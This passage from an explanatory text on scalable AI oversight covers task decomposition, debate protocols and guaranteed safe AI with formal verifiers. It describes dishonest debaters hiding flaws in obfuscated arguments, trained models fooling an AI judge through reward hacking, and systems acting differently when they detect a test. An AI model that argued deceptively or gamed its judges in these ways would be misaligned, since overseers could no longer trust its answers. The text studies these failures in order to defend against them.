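Training with this method requires only that a person working with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Even a 10% improvement gives the model something to learn. Checking an answer requires much more, because people must be able to judge each part without seeing the whole, and correct parts must add up to a correct whole. These two conditions are close to Simon's near-decomposability, applied to questions instead of machines.

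### Judges who saw one step of an argument

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested the stronger assumption in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built an argument for the claim from subclaims, each backed by short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. The judges had not read the review, and each rated a single step, such as how likely the claim was if all its subclaims were true. An argument passed only if every step did. Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims.

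With the cut-offs that worked best, the judges' ratings counted as accepting 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. This is 69% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. But Ought chose those cut-offs after seeing the data, and other reasonable cut-offs gave 59% or 55%. Judges who saw the claim with quotations and no subclaims reached 65%, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra level of splitting helped.

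One false claim the method accepted was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations from a review called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Clues to this were scattered through the review, such as a mention that one character was a college graduate, but no short quotation could correct the impression. Under one setting the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them judges had overlooked that necessary evidence was missing. Such gaps are hard to find by checking one step at a time, because the missing evidence isn't in any of the steps.

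### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI split the task of summarising a whole book into smaller summarising tasks. Their model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book. The people who trained the model compared each summary only with the text it was made from, so they never had to read the book. Reading it would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive.

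For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries the readers wrote themselves. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries from any of the smaller tasks, because errors from every level ended up in them.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he means a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A person checking a higher-level summary built from this one would have seen the proposal in the source text and marked the new summary as accurate, even though it was wrong about the book. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries could miss details in mystery novels that matter only later, or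 a slow build-up of love or resentment in which no single detail is worth including in a chapter summary.

With the tree of summaries, a reader could trace some failures, such as a stray fact, back to the original passage. Newer models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody needs the method for novels any more. But people still have difficulty checking answers about material that is too long for them to read.

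### A million moves without a mistake

The most impressive success of extreme splitting so far is on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, both of which went into the next prompt.

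A model that gets 99% of moves right should make its first mistake after about 100 moves. The system therefore asked for each move several times and accepted an answer only when it led every other answer by k votes.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, each vote is independent and right with probability 0.99, and voting stops when one answer is k votes ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any run that the right answer wins gives a run that the wrong answer wins. The original run has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (0.99 ÷ 0.01)ᵏ = 99ᵏ times as likely as the swapped run. This is true of every such pair, so the odds that the right answer wins are 99ᵏ to 1. With a lead of 3, voting gives the wrong answer on average once in 99³ + 1 = 970,300 steps. The chance of a million correct steps in a row is (1 − 1/970,300)^1,000,000, or about 36%.

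| Lead required | Average votes per step | Wrong decisions | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.08 | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Adding one more vote per step makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

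The real model erred roughly once in 1,000 short answers, so a lead of 3 votes was enough, and the system completed every move correctly. But the model's errors were not fully independent. Long or badly formatted answers were wrong more often and tended to be wrong on the same steps, so the system discarded them and asked the model again. One step still took 18 rounds of voting.

If the model is more likely to get a step wrong than right, voting makes an error even more likely. Suppose each vote is right only 40% of the time. Requiring a lead of 3 votes to win gives the right answer a 23% chance, and requiring a lead of 10 gives it less than 2%.

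The puzzle suits this treatment unusually well:

- A short list of discs and pegs describes the position completely, so no call needs to know how the game got there.
- The prompt supplies the strategy, which leaves the model only to carry it out.
- Each step has one correct answer in a fixed format, so a program can count identical votes.
- The steps are about equally hard.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model can follow instructions for a very long time. They hope that similar systems will be safer, because each call receives little information about the world and small models can do most of the work. That argument resembles Drexler's case for bounded services, and it depends on finding a good way to split the task. The transit question has no complete short description and no agreed strategy, and two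 good answers to it would rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from letting models choose how to split the multiplication of large numbers, but leave open which important problems cannot be split this way.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Voting removes careless mistakes. A model that is rewarded for persuading people may produce mistakes that aren't careless.

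Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 partly so that people could check answers to hard questions. Two strong models argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One splits its case into subclaims, the other challenges one of them as false, and they debate that subclaim in the same way. A dispute over a large piece of software might end with which version of a library is installed, which the judge can look up. The judge has to follow just one path through the argument, but this works only if the opponent can locate the flaw.

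In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, many about physics questions. They found and stopped several tricks, such as evasive answers and shifting definitions, but could not solve what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could find the faulty step.

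A debater can defend a false answer by picking a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, either the debater is defending something true, or the argument contains so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them. The debater doesn't need to know which assumptions are false.

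*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a huge number made by multiplying two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of these assertions is false. To identify a false one, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and RSA encryption relies on that being hard. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this trick, since factoring is famously difficult, but they found the flawed physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.

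An honest argument can be just as long, and the dishonest side can always say that it must contain an error somewhere. If a 1,000-step argument has one flaw, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it and would have to check 500 for an even chance. After the Tempe crash, investigators could read what each stage had produced and find the rule responsible, but being able to read every step of an obfuscated argument isn't enough to find the flaw.

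Barnes and Christiano concluded that, without further help, people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them, and that this limits amplification as well as debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reply, the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and must say whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to how far off the probability is. A person judges the last and smallest claim.

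Suppose the prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and challenges the estimate as too low. It gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so hiding the flaw does not improve the prover's average score.

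The guarantee for an honest prover holds only if the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim that could come up. Irving explains that without this condition one could restate a problem mathematically so that it always seemed to have plenty of independent evidence. The number of subclaims per round must also be small, because the bound on the estimator's computation grows with 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, a factor of about a billion when q is 10.

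The most restrictive condition is stability. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are overturned, which would bring their share down to half, so ρ is 4. Now suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one step, chosen at random, is always wrong. Each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion fails every time, so ρ is 100.

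Prover-estimator debate therefore suits conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence, and it suits long deductions badly. A true claim loses if the prover can find only a fragile argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe direction to err, because the protocol cannot tell a fragile true argument from an obfuscated false one. Against a dishonest prover, the estimator can still win on average even when the argument is unstable. (In 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from how they had first defined stability.)

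In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler protocol, in which the opponent wins outright by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. If a prover says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, one bad paper would overturn it, so the prover loses. If the prover says that two thirds of the papers support it, ρ is 4, as in the drug example. When the claim is false, an opponent who checks one of the supporting papers at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie.

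With three levels of such arguments, each debate has a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching the lie, so about 300 debates would catch it with 99% probability. The full tree would have 99³, or nearly a million, claims at the bottom. The result holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgement is the answers people give.

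All this assumes that the people who answer the smallest questions get them right. Ought's judges disagreed widely about single steps in arguments about film reviews. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts the same in safety research. Experts may disagree about a small question, such as how much a particular experiment reveals about whether a model is scheming, no matter how finely they divide the larger one.

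| Property | Tree of questions and answers | Model trained to imitate its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Readable intermediate results | Strong: each step is in ordinary language | Weak: training discards the steps |
| Part-by-part testing | Partial: a judge may lack context from elsewhere | Weak: the model answers as a whole |
| Fault containment | Weak in book summaries, good where independent votes correct each step | Weak: no barrier inside the model |
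| Local repair | Good: people can correct one answer and redo those above it | Weak: retraining can change any answer |
| Limited authority | Good if each call can return only a short answer | Depends on the tools the model gets |
| Traceable failure | Good for a wrong fact, poor for an obfuscated argument | Weak: no subanswers to trace |

### What trained debaters did in 2026

A proof that honesty wins doesn't ensure that training will produce honest debaters. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play the prover-estimator game. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Li and colleagues expect their protocol to be easier to train, because the best strategy for one side doesn't depend on what the other does. Guan and Hou ran their experiment too early to test that protocol.

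Ordinary debates, in which the judge reads the whole exchange, have gone better. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer unopposed. Debate gave better results on code, logic and mathematics problems if the judge was above a certain level of ability. In one successful pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged, but the gap in ability between them is narrow compared with the gap between a person and a much more capable model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is somewhat encouraging about human judges, but less so about using a weak model to stand in for them.

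Debate also helped during training. A model that learns from another model's verdicts may learn to fool this judge, whose accuracy then collapses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that adding a debating opponent prevented the collapse, although accuracy levelled off lower than with training on known correct answers. It is still unknown whether the benefit carries over to questions without checkable answers, where people most need the method.

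None of these results establishes that people can split such questions into parts they can judge separately. Christiano and colleagues left a convincing demonstration to future work in 2018, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still calls it an open question which tasks people can usefully split.

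## Guaranteed safe AI, a plan to prove safety from a model of the world

Debate and iterated amplification both depend on people to judge the smallest steps correctly. Guaranteed safe AI relies instead on a program that checks proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers to establish, before a powerful AI system acts, that its actions will stay within stated limits. They doubt that testing alone is enough assurance, because testers may miss a flaw and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% a decade.

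### The world model, the specification and the verifier

The proposal has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes.

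The certificate can either prove that a harm never happens or put an upper limit on its probability. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where its builders are unsure, the model should, if possible, allow for more outcomes than could really happen. Dalrymple and colleagues rank many versions of each part by how much safety they would provide.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
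|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have audited in full |
| Safety specification | Rules in ordinary language that another AI interprets | Formal rules that people wrote by hand to cover a comprehensive range of harms |
| Verifier | Whatever tests the developer thinks of | A proof, or a firm upper limit on the probability of failure |

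The AI system itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, because its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them. Another untrusted AI can search for the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as a completed sudoku is easier to check than to solve. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. Like Lean, such a checker rejects an invalid proof even if a deceptive AI wrote it.

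People therefore have to trust the checker, the world model, the specification and the hardware, but not the AI. Run-time assurance similarly divides a machine into trusted and untrusted parts. Dalrymple also credits Drexler, whose later Open Agency Model separated specifying a task, solving it and checking the solution.

Dalrymple and colleagues think a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable AI system. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They add that only experiments can show which is easier in a given field.

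### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a neural network controls the valve that fills a water tank, and the tank overflows above 1,000 litres. The valve takes a minute to respond, so each command sets the flow for the following minute. Let x be the litres in the tank now, u the litres that will flow in during the next minute, c the litres the network requests for the minute after that, and d the litres people draw off in the next minute. None of these can be negative.

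The world model has two equations:

next level = x + u − d

next flow = c

The specification is that x never exceeds 1,000. Engineers cannot prove this from the specification alone. If the level is 990 and 20 litres are on the way, the tank is within its limit, but it will overflow in the next minute if nobody draws water, whatever the network does. Engineers therefore need an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. Here the invariant is x + u ≤ 1,000, which counts the water already on the way.

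A small program checks every command. It passes the command on if c is at most 1,000 − x − u, and otherwise closes the valve. The proof takes three steps:

1. The engineers start the tank with x + u at 1,000 or less.
2. If the invariant holds now, the next level plus the next flow is x + u − d + c. Since d is never negative, this is at most x + u + c. The checker has either kept that total within 1,000 or set c to zero, so the invariant still holds.
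3. The invariant therefore holds every minute. Since u is never negative, the level never exceeds 1,000.

If the level is 970 with 20 litres on the way and the network asks for 15 more, the checker closes the valve because only 10 more would be safe. The proof holds however the network chooses its commands and however much water people use, as long as they never pour any back. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way in general, by listing a range of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them.

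Engineers call the quantity x + u − 1,000 a barrier function. It starts at or below zero, cannot rise above zero under the model, and is positive in every state where the tank has overflowed. For complicated systems, an AI can search for such a function, and a much simpler program can check it.

Suppose the valve's seal wears out, and half a litre a minute leaks into the tank even when the valve is closed. The real next level is x + u + 0.5 − d, but nobody has changed the model. During the day, people use more water than the leak adds, so the readings remain consistent with the model. One night the tank is full, the valve is closed and nobody uses water. After eight hours, 240 litres have spilled over the top. The proof is still valid, but only for a tank whose valve closes fully.

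Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a backup if any appear. In this tank, the gauge reading would rise while the valve was shut, which the model rules out. But the monitor might not detect this until the tank was full. Closing the same valve would not help, so the backup would have to be an overflow pipe or a second valve.

If the engineers add the leak to the model, they can no longer prove that the tank never overflows, because it would overflow on a long enough night. They could instead guarantee that it won't overflow in the next eight hours by keeping x + u at or below 760 and closing the valve for that period. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend limited periods for some systems, with a shutdown or a safe mode at the end unless the verifier approves another period.

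They also suggest including the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million for each minute, this lower bound is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. Someone still has to estimate ε, and an engineer who had never considered a leaking valve would probably set it too low.

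| Property | What guaranteed safe AI would provide |
|---|---|
| Readable intermediate results | Good for the model and specification, though a proof may be too long to read |
| Part-by-part testing | Good for the checker, partial for the world model, which engineers can never compare with every real situation |
| Fault containment | Strong for faults in the AI, weak for errors in the model |
| Local repair | Good: engineers can correct the model and search for a new proof |
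| Limited authority | Strong: no output takes effect without approval |
| Traceable failure | Good: if the checker works, the fault is in the model, the specification or the hardware |

### People, cells and forgotten harms

A valve is easy to model once someone thinks to include leaks, but some of the uses that Dalrymple and colleagues propose require an adequate model of people or of the human body, and nobody has one. Their medical adviser, for example, would need a model of human physiology and disease. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to measure.

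One of their replies is that a model can include its own uncertainty, for instance by allowing for a range of human behaviour. This works for the tank because nothing people do with their taps can make it overflow. But if a model of a chatbot's users allowed them to do anything with an answer, it would include harmful uses of almost every answer, so the verifier would approve almost nothing. To make the chatbot useful, its developers would have to narrow the range, which means predicting what people will do.

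Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system could carry out elaborate plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, this would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an AI system could do great harm with an accurate model of one plan, whereas a guarantee must cover every route to the harm. The accurate model might also exist only inside the network, where nobody could read it.

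Their most general reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. After the flood, an investigator could check the assumptions made about the tank and find the one about the valve. This is an advantage over a network with no stated assumptions, but the list may still be incomplete.

Specifications can also omit harms. The tank's specification forbids overflowing but not running dry, so a controller that never opened the valve would satisfy it and leave every household without water. "Harm" in general is much harder to define, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can specify a measurable substitute, but a system that optimises hard for it may still cause harm.

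Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the difficulty isn't unique to their approach, because most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do. They would begin with narrow devices, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a proof could rely on a list of forbidden sequences rather than a model of the human body, but it would not protect against a pathogen missing from the list.

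They also point out that engineers can sometimes specify a whole system more easily than its parts. For example, a rule can set how far a car must stay from pedestrians without formally defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, although the car still has to detect pedestrians, as with RSS.

The remaining objection is cost, since proving even simple properties of software used to require scarce experts. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this work. They also expected the cost per system to fall once developers could reuse good specifications and methods, whereas developers have to repeat thorough tests for every new system.

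### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, started a programme to put the plan into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA published his plan in early 2024, and work began that summer.

According to *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, ARIA's programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does. It divided the work into tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI that could use those tools, and applications. Candidate applications included balancing the electricity grid, managing supply chains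 and designing clinical trials.

In June 2025 ARIA invited teams to bid to lead the machine-learning work. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for this work. ARIA cancelled the competition that autumn. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the skills he had planned to pay for would soon appear in ordinary commercial models. ARIA moved the £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's total budget, to the tools.

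ARIA then dropped its planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to AI than a general chat service. ARIA had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that events had proved this wrong. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

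According to ARIA, the supply-chain project's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply, built mathematical models of the process and identified promising uses. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This is useful groundwork, but it is not yet evidence that an AI system can run a drug supply chain under a guarantee.

ARIA had better evidence that proofs could protect software. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. But the effort of proving grew too fast as systems got larger. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help write proofs for production software and hardware. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.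 ARIA's 2026 call also sought teams to attack security-critical systems, which could expose weaknesses that a model had left out.

The programme still separates an untrusted AI from a small checker, but it now uses the checker mainly on code that AI writes. A proof that a program lacks a certain kind of security flaw doesn't establish that the AI that wrote it will behave safely elsewhere. A proof about the software that confines an agent comes closer to the original aim, because it could show that the software limits the agent's authority without anyone having to predict the agent's behaviour.

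### Proofs written by AI in 2026

Dalrymple's expectation that AI would make proofs easier to produce has held up well. On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof filled about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Reading them at one line a second, without stopping, would take a person more than 16 months.

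Nobody has to read the whole proof, because Lean checked every step. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, people still have to confirm that the final statement and its definitions mean what they should. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues also found 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that needed resolving. One was a problem in an argument for a major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they proved another way.

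Nine days later Axiom released a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* gives the Lean version's length as about 16 million lines.

In both projects the agents began with arguments that mathematicians had already written. Most software has no such proof to translate, so verifying it is a better test of the plan. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Experts had historically needed years to write such proofs. Compiled code is what a processor runs, so a proof about it doesn't depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly. Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude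 Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

Smaller projects now take less work too. In July 2025, the developers of a blockchain system spent four person-weeks proving by hand that any transaction the system accepted could pay its fees. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* estimates that AI agents could now do more than 95% of that proof. The developers haven't repeated the work to test this estimate, but it is plausible given the results of the larger projects.

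The cost objection is therefore much weaker than it was in 2024 for mathematics and ordinary software, but it remains serious for neural networks that control physical systems. Ammann thinks directly proving that a network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible, so she hopes AI can instead find barrier functions and similar certificates that a small program can check. The tank's checker avoided this problem by examining each command rather than the network.

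### What cheaper proofs do for models and specifications

Mathematicians define what a group is, so a proof about groups can't fail because their model left something out. Proofs about software are slightly less certain. Processors have documented instructions, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware. Cells and people have no such documentation, so researchers have to learn how they behave through observation and experiments such as clinical trials, which faster proofs don't shorten.

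Proofs that are quick to produce can still help engineers improve a model. They could retry the tank's proof with a leaking valve, a gauge that sticks or a pipe that delivers more water than its rating. Whenever the proof failed, they would know that safety depended on the assumption they had changed, and they could inspect that part or add a backup. AI can suggest more variations than a person has time to think of. But someone must still find out which of them can happen in the real tank, and the list may omit an important one.

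Writing a formal specification often reveals mistakes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had a model translate some of the company's software into Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this a success, because formalising a program forces people and models to state their assumptions. But they note that it doesn't prove the program is correct, and they think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

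Letting AI write the specification as well as the program creates a risk of common-cause failure. If one model writes both and misunderstands the request, it may make the same mistake in each. The proof will then pass, because the checker compares the program only with the specification, not with what the user wanted.

AI is more useful here for looking for behaviour that a specification permits but nobody would want. For the tank, it could produce the controller that never opens the valve, and any reviewer would immediately see the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases in which two proposed specifications disagree. Ammann expects human review to concentrate on specifications and assumptions as proofs get longer, so ARIA is funding tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions.

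Reviewers will find it harder to agree on what counts as harmful advice from a chatbot, or on how much risk is acceptable. A verifier might show that a tank will flood the flat below no more than once a century, but the people who live there may still think that is too often. ARIA is also funding research into how the people affected could decide such questions together.
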